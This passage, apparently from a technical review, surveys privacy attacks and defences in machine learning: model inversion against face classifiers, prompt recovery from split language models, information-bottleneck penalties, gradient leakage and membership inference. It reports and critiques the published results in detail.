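At α = 0.3, the target becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Training on this softer target discourages overconfidence and is a common way to improve accuracy. At α = −0.3, the target becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). No probability can reach 1.2, so training keeps raising Alice's score and lowering the others, however certain the model already is.

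Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, proposed negative label smoothing as a defence. With α = −0.05, it cut PPA's attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 94.3% to 14.3%, and the model's task accuracy from 94.9% to 91.5%. The model's confidence scores also became less reliable, with calibration error rising from 0.06 to 0.15. Positive smoothing made the attack more successful, raising its accuracy on CelebA from 81.8% to 92.9%.

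They illustrated the mechanism with a toy model that sorts points on a plane into three classes. The attacker started from a point in one class and moved it until the model assigned a 95% probability to another. With positive smoothing, the model's confidence was high only near its training data, so the attack took 3,113 steps and ended close to a real training point. With negative smoothing, its confidence was high almost everywhere, so the attack took 53 steps and ended just across the class boundary, far from any training data.

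For faces, they also traced the attack's failure to one stage. Starting from the same set of faces, a search guided by an ordinary model succeeded 83.3% of the time, while one guided by a negatively smoothed model succeeded 17.1% of the time. When the smoothed model was used only to choose the starting faces and the ordinary model guided the search, the success rate was 70.2%. Most of the protection therefore came from disrupting the search. With the smoothed model as the guide, the suggested direction kept changing between steps and sometimes reversed.

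This left open how much information the defence had removed. Struppek and colleagues found that the defence mixed different people's representations more in the last hidden layer, which could mean that the model distinguished their features less clearly. But it had a negligible effect on BREP, the attack that uses only the top label and so does not depend on the model's confidence. They described whether other attacks could be adjusted to do better as a critical question.

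According to Smith and colleagues, the 2023 tests had included a different loss and larger steps, but never together. One of the new attack losses borrows the defence's idea by setting a target above 1 for Alice. The pull on her score then stays at about 0.05 even when the model is certain, so the search no longer stalls. Using this loss with larger steps raised attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 10.5% to 69.2%. The faces also became closer to the real photographs, with the FaceNet distance falling from 1.217 to 0.796.

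The standard attack almost always failed, but maps of the model's responses during it already traced the eyes, nose and mouth. The model still held recognisable information about faces that the standard search could not use.

Some of the protection survived. On CelebA, the adapted attacks were hardly more accurate than the standard one against the model trained with negative label smoothing, but 24 points more accurate against the undefended model. Nobody knows whether the smoothed model really reveals less or the attacks need further adjustment. The data a network is first trained on may also matter. *Rank Matters* (2024) reports that negative smoothing strongly obstructed an attack on a network first trained on ImageNet's general photographs, but was much less effective when the network was first trained on a large collection of faces.

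### Which classifier judges the faces

Smith and colleagues also scored the same reconstructions with two classifiers, the usual Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained Inception-v3, which should rely more on visible features. On real FaceScrub photographs, the classifiers were 96.9% and 93.3% accurate respectively.

The two classifiers' results differed most for models that had also been adversarially trained. For the more robust of these models, the usual classifier recognised the target in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while the adversarially trained classifier recognised it in 90.1% of the same images. On FaceScrub, switching to the adversarially trained classifier lowered the undefended model's score to 46.3% and BiDO's from 75.4% to 49.4%, which erased BiDO's apparent benefit. On CelebA, the switch raised the undefended model's score slightly, from 45.9% to 51.8%.

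Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual score understates leakage from models that rely on visible features. They do not treat either classifier as the truth, and the results for undefended models on FaceScrub suggest the opposite. Ho and colleagues' checks with Gemini 2.0 had also shown the usual score to be too high, and they re-scored several defences in the same way. The table gives their results for the standard PPA attack on another network, ResNet-101. The RoLSS defence removes one of the network's shortcut connections between layers.

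| Training | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy, usual classifier | Attack accuracy, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| TL-DMI | 92.5% | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| RoLSS | 93.0% | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2% | 16.6% | 10.5% |

TL-DMI cut measured leakage by 50 points on the usual score but by less than 4 on Gemini's, which also showed it protecting people less well than RoLSS. Ho and colleagues suggest that freezing the early layers makes it harder for misleading patterns to carry over from the attacked model to the classifier. If so, most of the 50-point drop came from fewer false matches.

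Gemini agreed with people better than the usual classifier did. Ho and colleagues found that it accepted 15% of the reconstructions that people judged to have failed, compared with 44% for the classifier. Smith and colleagues did not have people or a general-purpose model judge the reconstructions from their adapted attacks. The drop in FaceNet distance suggests that those faces were better likenesses, but the share that a person would recognise could be well below the reported attack accuracy.

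### How well robustness predicts leakage

Smith and colleagues tested Torp and colleagues' formula for predicting leakage from robustness. They refitted it to 16 models: the undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI versions on both datasets and both networks. They then used it to predict how much 32 models trained in eight other ways would leak.

The formula fit the held-out models better with adaptive attacks and the adversarially trained classifier than with the standard attack and the usual classifier. Its score rose from 0.598 to 0.740 (1 would be a perfect fit), and its typical error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points.

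Changing the classifier produced most of the improvement, raising the score to 0.701 with the same attack. A quarter of the held-out models had also undergone adversarial training. If the classifier favours such models, the fit would improve without showing that a person would recognise more of the faces.

An error of 16 points is also too large for judging an individual defence, so a robustness score can help identify models that may be vulnerable but can't replace testing them with an attack. On FaceScrub, the Trap-MID and TL-DMI versions of ResNet-152 had almost the same robustness. Both scored zero at the two larger sizes of change, and they scored 85.6% and 83.6% at the smallest. Yet the adaptive attack succeeded 87.3% of the time against Trap-MID and 45.9% of the time against TL-DMI. With the adversarially trained classifier, the figures were 65.5% and 33.8%.

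### Robust Privacy

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, found that a defence that adds robustness reduced leakage to an attacker who sees only the model's top label, which would be surprising if robust models leak more. Their defence changes how the trained model's answers are produced without changing the model itself. For each query, the server makes N copies of the input, adds different random noise of size σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

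This procedure, called randomised smoothing, can come with a certificate that the answer would be the same for every input within a distance R of the one submitted:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The bounds come from a sample, so the certificate may be wrong with a small probability α. When it is right, two inputs within the radius give the same label, and an observer can only guess which one the user submitted. The observer is therefore correct with probability at most ½ + α/2.

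The guarantee covers a small neighbourhood around each input. If p_A is 0.99, p_B is 0.01 and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.23. In a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by about half a brightness level reaches this radius. The guarantee therefore hides which of several nearly identical photographs the user sent, but it does not hide who is in them.

Jin and colleagues tested the defence on CelebA against BREP, which finds its direction by making small changes to a face and checking whether the label changes. Inside a region where the label stays the same, those changes give the attacker no information. The table shows results with 100 noisy copies per query. Randomised response, one of the alternatives, occasionally replaces the correct answer with a random wrong one.

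| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, attack accuracy fell to 4%. Raising the number of copies from 10 to 100 improved both privacy and accuracy but took ten times as much computation per query.

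The certificate does not guarantee these measured results, because in this experiment the server returned the majority label without checking whether it could certify that label. The task accuracies may also be inflated. The unprotected model classified all 1,000 test images correctly, whereas Smith and colleagues' undefended CelebA models scored about 85%, so the images may have been unusually easy or part of the training data. The comparison with DP-SGD does not test meaningful differential privacy, because ε ranged from about 3 million to 115 million.

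Jin and colleagues also tested attribute inference, using 100,000 insurance records. The attacker knew everything about a person except their age and saw whether the model called them high-risk. Without the defence, a high-risk label was typically compatible with a 23.5-year range of ages. Smoothing widened this to 30 years but lowered accuracy from 100% to 84.2%. Lighter smoothing gave a range of 27.7 years and an accuracy of 92.9%.

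### Why both results can be true

The attackers in the two studies have different access. Smith and colleagues' attacker has the weights and could skip the smoothing, as with Stealthy Shield. Jin and colleagues' attacker sees one label per query, and smoothing removes the small changes in that label that the attack depends on. Negative label smoothing had the reverse weakness. It disrupted attacks that follow the model's confidence but did little against BREP.

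The two studies also concern different kinds of robustness. Adversarial training changes what a network learns and may push it towards visible features of the people in its training data. Smoothing at query time leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not make the network learn more about anyone's face. The Robust Privacy certificate guarantees protection only for details of the input that a user submits, so people in the training data benefit only if the attacker's search fails.

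Jin and colleagues ran BREP with its recommended settings, so it is unknown whether the attack would still fail if the attacker adapted. The same kind of fixed test had made negative label smoothing look strong. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could get around their defence by first copying the protected model. When they trained a second network to copy a smoothed image classifier from its labels alone, the copy's accuracy rose and fell with the classifier's, and they concluded that smoothing does not prevent copying. They did not test smoothing against LOKT, which inverts copies of this kind.

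## Hiding a user's prompt in a split language model

A chatbot prompt may contain a diagnosis, a client's name or an unpublished plan. With split inference, the user's device runs the language model's first layers and sends the resulting representation, instead of the text, to a company's server. But someone with access to the server may try to recover the prompt from that representation. The defences in this section therefore try to make the model forget a live input rather than its training data.

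A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one list of numbers per token. An attacker can run known text through the device's layers and train a network to predict which token produced each list. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, tested this attack on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 32 layers. The attack recovered 84.7% of the tokens when the device ran four layers and 81.1% when it ran 16.

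Forgetting is harder in a language model than in a classifier. A gender classifier can discard almost everything about a photograph, but a language model needs most of the words in a prompt to continue it sensibly.

### Training adapters against an attacker

Noorbakhsh and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and insert an adapter, a small trainable module, after each of the four layers on the device. The adapter squeezes each token's list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA-2-7B) down to a smaller width r and expands it again. The adapters train against an adversary that guesses each token from its list, and they minimise

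(1 − λ) × next-token loss − λ × adversary's loss

The next-token loss is low when the whole model, including the server's part, gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The adversary updates its weights three times for every update of the adapters. This training is adversarial censoring with the token itself as the sensitive attribute.

The stated aim is to minimise the mutual information between the representation and the prompt. But as in the tweet experiments, an adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on that information, so the adversary can fail even when the representation still contains a lot of information about the prompt. The adversary also guesses each token from that token's list alone, although the model's layers mix information from earlier tokens into later ones.

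Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that an attacker's information about each token, summed over all the tokens, is always at least the attacker's information about the whole prompt. This is not true in general. If a prompt consists of two independent fair bits and the attacker learns only whether they match, the attacker has 1 bit of information about the prompt but none about either bit alone.

### Why a small correction hides nothing

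Many adapters add a correction to a layer's output instead of replacing it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that such a correction cannot reduce the mutual information if it is deterministic and never makes two different outputs identical. For example, if a layer's output is h and the correction is −0.5h, the server receives 0.5h, and an attacker can double it to recover h.

The proof applies the data processing inequality in both directions. The corrected output and h hold the same amount of information because each can be calculated from the other. Calculating h from the corrected output is possible whenever a change in h changes the correction by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of that change. It would be impossible with a correction of −h, because the corrected output would always be zero.

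The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Adapters that added a correction to the output cut the accuracy of the adversary used in training to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens. For this reason, the paper's own adapters replace the output instead of adding to it.

Replacing the output does not guarantee that information is lost. Compressing 4,096 numbers into 256 must turn some different lists into the same one, but real text may never produce those lists. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also tested principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. At a width of 256, it lowered attack accuracy on airline reviews only from 88.4% to 87.2%.

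### What the width guarantees

A second theorem links leakage to the width:

information about a token ≤ r × log₂(2B/ε)

Each of the r numbers lies between −B and B, and ε is the precision at which it is stored. If a number can take 256 distinguishable values, it holds at most 8 bits, so a width of 256 allows up to 2,048 bits per token. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 15 bits. At this precision, the bound would restrict leakage only at a width of 1.

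They also prove that the chance of recovering a whole prompt is at most (I + 1) / log₂(number of possible prompts), where I is the mutual information in bits. The proof assumes that every sequence of tokens is equally likely. Real prompts are much more predictable, so an attacker can guess many of the missing tokens. With the width bound substituted for I, the limit is also far above 100% at the widths they tested, so any protection has to be shown by experiment.

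### Attack accuracy and perplexity

Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured usefulness by perplexity, or how uncertain a language model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

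The experiments used three language models and three kinds of text, with prompts of at most 32 tokens. Three attackers tried to recover the tokens: the adversary from training, a classifier trained afresh, and a search for inputs that would produce the observed representation. At a width of 256, the highest of the three attack accuracies was:

| Model | Text | No defence | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
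|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Airline reviews | 90.2% | 88.1% | 56.5% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Medical | 87.1% | 86.0% | 60.8% | 39.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Legal | 96.5% | 95.0% | 51.4% | 24.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Airline reviews | 92.4% | 91.5% | 63.4% | 38.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Medical | 88.7% | 83.5% | 53.7% | 34.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Legal | 96.7% | 92.9% | 53.8% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Airline reviews | 96.5% | 90.4% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
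| LLaMA-2-13B | Medical | 97.3% | 96.0% | 41.4% | 18.4% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Legal | 96.7% | 94.9% | 42.3% | 17.9% |

The perplexity at the same width was:

| Model | Text | No defence | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Airline reviews | 44.7 | 45.6 | 52.1 | 83.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Medical | 29.4 | 29.4 | 30.1 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Legal | 11.4 | 12.2 | 24.3 | 24.6 |
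| LLaMA-2-7B | Airline reviews | 33.7 | 38.0 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Medical | 25.9 | 34.1 | 60.1 | 82.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Legal | 7.8 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Airline reviews | 16.9 | 20.1 | 34.0 | 140.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Medical | 25.1 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Legal | 9.4 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |

The weight on privacy mattered much more than the width. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and text, the highest attack accuracy was:

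| Width | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 90.9% | 51.7% | 30.7% |
| 512 | 91.6% | 54.9% | 36.1% |
| 1,024 | 92.4% | 53.9% | 39.7% |

Without a defence, the average was 93.6%. At the two larger weights, quadrupling the width lowered perplexity by at most about a sixth.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues say that the fresh attackers closely tracked the training adversary, but the two differ widely in some of the results. For LLaMA-2-7B on medical text, with a width of 256 and λ = 0.9, the training adversary recovered 12.5% of the tokens and the fresh classifier recovered 34.8%. The loss rewards the adapters for making the adversary wrong, not just uncertain, which may explain part of the gap.

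The paper's comparison with other defences lists accuracies of 50.8%, 51.0% and 51.2% for the fresh classifier on LLaMA-2-7B. In the main results, those figures belong to the training adversary, and the fresh classifier's are 63.4%, 53.7% and 53.8%. With the corrected figures, the adapters lose most of their advantage on airline reviews, where simple random noise held the attacker to 64.9% at a better perplexity (75.2 against 90.1). The adapters were clearly better on legal text, where the same noise left attack accuracy at 85.8%.

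An attacker who recovers half the tokens does not necessarily learn anything private. In one legal example, the attack recovered 59.4% of the tokens but missed the applicant's year of birth and city. Noorbakhsh and colleagues count every token outside a list of 118 common words and punctuation marks as sensitive. They report that the attacker recovered 54% to 58% of sensitive tokens at λ = 0.9, compared with 88% to 99% of common ones. These figures are inconsistent with the main results, which put overall accuracy below 45% for the same model, width and weight, because overall accuracy must lie between the accuracies for sensitive and common tokens.

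The scoring also counts only exact matches as recovered. In a medical example at λ = 0.3, the original prompt asked about patients with "Gangrene" and the attacker recovered "gangrene", but the word was still scored as protected.

### Protecting the response as well

The answer to a prompt can be as private as the prompt. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) considers a model split into three parts. The user's device runs the first four layers (the head) and the last four (the tail), and the server runs the body between them. The user first fine-tunes the model on private data, then asks it private questions.

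Someone at the server can try to recover both the prompt and the response. The tail usually changes little during further training, so feeding the body's output into the original, public tail gives a good guess at the response. To guess the prompt, the attacker trains a small model on 50 example texts to predict the tokens from the head's output. The attacker then adjusts both guesses, 50 tokens at a time, until the original head produces a similar output. In Gu and colleagues' tests without a defence, the attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how many short runs of words two texts share.

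Their defence, ADMI, places a variational bottleneck between the head and the body. A decoder converts the bottleneck's noisy representation back into a form the body can use, and the device sends only that to the server. Training minimises

task loss + α × bottleneck penalty + w × 1/(disagreement between the tails)

The task loss keeps the responses accurate, and the usual bottleneck penalty limits what the server receives about the prompt. The last term compares the new tail's predictions with those of the original, public tail. It falls from 10 to 0.2 as their cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement, rises from 0.1 to 5. Training therefore makes the two tails' predictions differ, so that the public tail no longer reveals the response. The weight w adjusts automatically so that this term's influence on training never exceeds a tenth of the task loss's.

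The bottleneck also removes meaning needed for the response. To restore it, an adapter on the device keeps an encoded copy of the head's original output, combines it with what the server returns, and passes the result to the tail. The copy never leaves the device. A good response does not prove that the representation sent to the server was still useful, because some of the meaning may have come from the copy.

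The table shows the METEOR score for task performance and the attack's BLEU score averaged over prompt and response. METEOR measures how closely a response matches a reference answer. Gu and colleagues also tested a bottleneck without the other parts of ADMI.

| Model | Data | Task, no defence | Task, ADMI | Attack, no defence | Attack, bottleneck only | Attack, ADMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
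| Llama3.2-3B | Finance | 0.560 | 0.516 | 0.868 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| Llama3-8B | Finance | 0.527 | 0.515 | 0.883 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Finance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.892 | 0.290 | 0.004 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Medical | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.901 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| Llama3-8B | Medical | 0.187 | 0.205 | 0.881 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.801 | 0.211 | 0.007 |
| Llama3.2-3B | General | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.876 | 0.062 | 0.011 |
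| Llama3-8B | General | 0.176 | 0.205 | 0.934 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 0.183 | 0.163 | 0.985 | 0.139 | 0.270 |

The bottleneck alone hid the prompt from this attack, whose BLEU score for prompts never exceeded 0.05. It did little to hide responses, on which an attacker who simply used the public tail still scored between 0.38 and 0.87. ADMI's protection of responses must therefore come from its other parts.

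ADMI failed to hide Qwen2.5-7B's responses to general questions. The public tail alone recovered them with a score of 0.757, compared with 0.807 without a defence. The combined attack scored only 0.489 on the same responses, so its refinement stage had made a good initial reconstruction worse. The averages in the table therefore understate what an attacker could learn about these responses.

The attackers may also have known too little. In its refinement stage, the attack compares its guesses with the output of the original head, which has neither the bottleneck nor the further training. Noorbakhsh and colleagues' fresh attacker trains on representations from the defended model, and someone who obtained a copy of the defended head could do the same against ADMI. ADMI also slowed text generation by 18% on Qwen2.5-7B and 25% on Llama3-8B, while Noorbakhsh and colleagues' adapters increased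 response time by 5.6% to 8.4%.

### The case against a fixed bell curve

ADMI needs its adapter because the bottleneck discards useful information. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference* that this is a general weakness of variational bottlenecks. The penalty pulls every representation towards the same fixed bell curve, which can remove information about the label as well as the input.

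The average penalty is the mutual information plus a term that measures how far the overall distribution of representations is from the bell curve. Suppose a coordinate is close to +2 for one label and −2 for the other, with a spread of 0.1. It carries 1 bit of information, but the penalty is 5.5 bits. Training can lower the penalty by moving the two groups closer together, which makes the labels harder to tell apart. The task loss counteracts this, so the objection shows that the penalty is wasteful but doesn't show that a variational bottleneck must fail.

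Their alternative, InfoScissors, trains a generator to reconstruct the input from the representation, and estimates the mutual information as

average log q(x|z) for true pairs − average log q(x|z) for mismatched pairs

where q(x|z) is the probability density the generator assigns to input x given representation z. Under their assumptions, this is half the difference between two squared errors. If the reconstruction's error is 20 when compared with the right photograph and 50 when compared with a random one, the estimate is 15 nats. When the reconstruction is no closer to the right photograph than to any other, it is zero. The device's layers learn to lower this estimate while the generator learns to reconstruct better.

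This penalises only information that helps rebuild the input. But the estimate is an upper bound only if the generator is close enough to the best possible one, and a weak generator can make a leaky representation look safe. A detail that affects few pixels, such as small print in a photograph, also contributes little to the error.

Duan and colleagues tested InfoScissors on small photographs, with the network's first layer and last block on the device and the rest on the server. They measured leakage by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, InfoScissors reduced it to below 0.2 while lowering task accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Against one of the two attacks, the other defences, including one with a variational bottleneck, could not reduce leakage as far even when they lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The attacker in that test had only 40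 labelled photographs, but InfoScissors also remained effective in a further test where the attacker had more.

### What conditional entropy proves about reconstruction

None of these penalties directly states how bad an attacker's reconstruction must be. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, prove a lower limit on the mean squared error of any attack:

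error ≥ (1/2πe) × exp(2 H(X|Z) / d)

Here d is the number of values in the input, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty (entropy) about the input, in nats, once the representation is known. An attacker minimises the error by guessing the average of all the inputs that fit the representation, and the error is then their variance. A bell curve has the most entropy for a given variance, so the variance must be at least that of a bell curve with the same entropy.

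If an attacker knows only that a pixel's value lies within a range 0.1 wide, the smallest possible error is 0.00083, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.00059. Each extra bit of uncertainty per pixel quadruples this bound.

Since H(X) is fixed by the data, raising H(X|Z) is the same as lowering I(X;Z), the aim of the bottleneck. Xia and colleagues estimate I(X;Z) differently, by adding noise to the representation and describing its distribution as a set of bell-shaped clusters. The penalty is the information needed to identify the cluster, plus the information that survives the noise within it. For a representation with one coordinate, four equally common clusters and a variance within each of three times the noise variance, this gives 2 + ½ log₂ 4 = 3 bits. Shrinking the clusters lowers the penalty, but moving them does not change it, so the penalty does not pull representations of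 different labels together as one based on a fixed bell curve can.

The theorem holds for any attacker, but it gives no usable figure for real photographs because nobody knows H(X). Xia and colleagues replace H(X) with a constant, so they can compare models but cannot state a guaranteed error. The limit also applies to the average over a dataset, and a face with many wrong pixels may still be recognisable.

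The researchers added the penalty to existing defences and trained new attackers with full access to the encoder and the training data. On FaceScrub, the average error for reconstructed test photographs rose by 40.1%, with no loss of task accuracy beyond that caused by the existing defences. The strongest combination raised the error from 0.0011 without any defence to 0.0211, but lowered task accuracy from 86.7% to 80.3%. On CIFAR-10, the average increase in error on test photographs was only 12.9%.

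### An earlier bottleneck against leaking gradients

All these attacks happen while someone is using a finished model. In federated learning, each device keeps its own data and sends gradients (the changes its data would make to the model's weights) to the server. The server can reconstruct the data by adjusting an artificial image until it produces the same gradients.

In *PRECODE*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021) placed a variational bottleneck just before the network's output layer. Its noise changes each time the attacker runs the network, so the attacker's search has no stable target. On CIFAR-10, the share of training images an attacker could reconstruct fell from 100% to zero for two simple networks and from 42% to zero for a third. Test accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

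PRECODE's protection depended on the attacker using all the gradients. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*, found that the noise mainly affects the gradients of the bottleneck and the layers after it. An attacker who ignores those and matches only the earlier layers' gradients can reconstruct the images again. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) describes another attack on PRECODE, which relies on the gradients still determining a single input.

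Moving the bottleneck to an early layer restores the protection but lowers accuracy and greatly increases the number of weights. Scheliga and colleagues therefore designed a convolutional version that needs fewer weights and can sit early in the network. They reported that it stopped the attacks they tested.

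## Regularisation against membership inference

Hiding a user's prompt does not protect the people whose records were used to train the model. If those records came from an HIV clinic, an attacker who uses membership inference to learn that a person's record was included also learns their diagnosis. Many defences against this attack use regularisation, a general term for training changes that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

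### How the loss reveals members

Suppose an attacker has eight records, four of which were in the training data and so tend to have lower losses.

| | Losses |
|---|---|
| Members | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.60 |
| Non-members | 0.03, 0.40, 0.90, 2.00 |

A loss of 0.01 means the model gave the correct label a probability of 99%, while a loss of 2.00 means 14%. One common attack guesses "member" whenever the loss is below the average training loss, which is 0.17 here. It flags three of the four members and one of the four non-members, so it is right on six of the eight examples, or 75%.

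A cruder attack uses only the top label and guesses "member" whenever the model is right. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

50% + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy)

If a model classifies every training record and 60% of new ones correctly, this attack is right 70% of the time. The formula gives a quick check on any defence whose developers report accuracy on both training and new records.

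### Ordinary regularisers

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes dropout as setting a random share of the weights to zero at each training step, which stops groups of weights from overfitting together. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the network learns a simpler function. Early stopping ends training before the training loss falls far below the loss on new data. Label smoothing discourages overconfidence on the training examples.

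Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested these and other regularisers on image classifiers. They used the loss attack and a learned attack, in which a second network predicts membership from the model's output probabilities. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, converted to accuracies. For each regulariser, it uses the setting that best resisted the loss attack while lowering the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

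| Training | Task accuracy | Loss attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 57.3% | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| Dropout | 56.5% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Early stopping | 56.7% | 81.8% | 74.6% |
| Weight decay | 55.9% | 77.9% | 81.6% |
| Label smoothing | 60.5% | 71.9% | 80.8% |
| Random cropping | 54.8% | 57.0% | 53.1% |

Dropout and early stopping barely helped, and weight decay and label smoothing made the learned attack more accurate. At the smoothing level that gave the best task accuracy, the learned attack was correct about 90% of the time. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the smoothed labels. For example, it might give the right label a probability of 0.5 for both a training picture and a new one, but spread the rest evenly for the training picture and give 0.3 to a similar label for the new one. Both pictures have the same loss, so the loss attack can't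 separate them, but an attacker who examines all the probabilities can.

Random cropping, which trains on a different crop of each picture every time, worked much better. Kaya and colleagues also measured how far they had to alter a picture before the model became confident about it. With random cropping on a simpler dataset, the loss attack did no better than guessing, but training pictures still needed 5% less alteration on average than new ones, which a future attack might exploit.

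### Adversarial regularisation

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, built the attack into training. A second network, h, receives a record, its label and the classifier's output, and estimates the probability that the record is a member. The classifier f is the solution to

min over f of [ task loss + λ × max over h of G(h) ]

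G(h) = ½ × average of ln h over members + ½ × average of ln(1 − h) over non-members

If h outputs 0.5 for every record, G is −0.69. If it outputs 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members, G rises to −0.11. Training alternates between the two networks. Several steps update the attack network to raise G, using training records and a separate reference set of non-members. One step then updates the classifier to lower both its task loss and the attack network's estimates for training records.

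For a fixed classifier, the best possible h depends on how common an output is among members relative to non-members. If an output is three times as common among members, h is 0.75. At a given task loss, the penalty is lowest when outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so the attacker can only guess. But a real attack network may perform much worse than the best possible one, as in the adversarial censoring of tweets.

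The table shows results on shopping records (Purchase100), hospital records (Texas100) and CIFAR-100. The values in the right-hand column come from applying the top-label formula to the accuracies Nasr and colleagues reported for the defended models.

| Data | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, defended | Reported attack, no defence | Reported attack, defended | Top-label attack, defended |
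|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 80.1% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| Texas100 | 51.9% | 47.5% | 63.0% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6% | 67.6% | 54.5% | 51.0% | 56.4% |

The crude top-label attack does better than the reported one against every defended model, partly because of how the reported attack was scored. Nasr and colleagues averaged the probability that their attack network, h, assigned to the correct answer, so a network that always assigned it 0.51 would score 51% even though all its guesses were right. The defence did reduce leakage, since the top-label attack would have been right 77% of the time against the undefended AlexNet, but it did not bring attackers' accuracy close to that of random guessing.

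Adversarial regularisation also had a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than weight decay. On Purchase100, weight decay strong enough to hold the reported attack to 50.6% accuracy cut task accuracy to 32.1%. But adversarial regularisation needed a lot of extra data. The Purchase100 result used 20,000 reference records, as many as the training set, and with only 1,000 the reported attack was right 59.2% of the time.

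### RelaxLoss

*RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) is a simpler method that needs neither an attack network nor reference data. It keeps the training loss near a target α, chosen so that the model could also reach it on new examples.

1. If the average loss is at or above α, update the weights as usual to lower it.
2. If it is below α, update the weights to raise it in even-numbered passes through the data.
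3. In odd-numbered passes, train instead towards a flattened target, which keeps the probability of the correct label and divides the rest equally among the others.

Flattening protects accuracy. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the correct label and 0.50 and 0.05 to two others, so it predicts the wrong label. The flattened target keeps the correct label at 0.45 and splits the rest equally, giving the other two 0.275 each. This makes the correct label the most probable without making the model more confident in it.

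On CIFAR-10, without a defence, a random member had a lower loss than a random non-member 84% of the time. This fell to 67% at α = 0.5 and 57% at α = 1. Chen and colleagues chose the most private setting that did not lower top-label accuracy and tested it with several attacks. Fixed attacks used thresholds tuned on undefended models, while adaptive attacks used thresholds tuned on models trained with RelaxLoss. The table gives the most accurate attack of each kind.

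| Data and network | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, RelaxLoss | Attack, no defence | Fixed attack, RelaxLoss | Adaptive attack, RelaxLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.5% | 73.8% | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33.2% | 35.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
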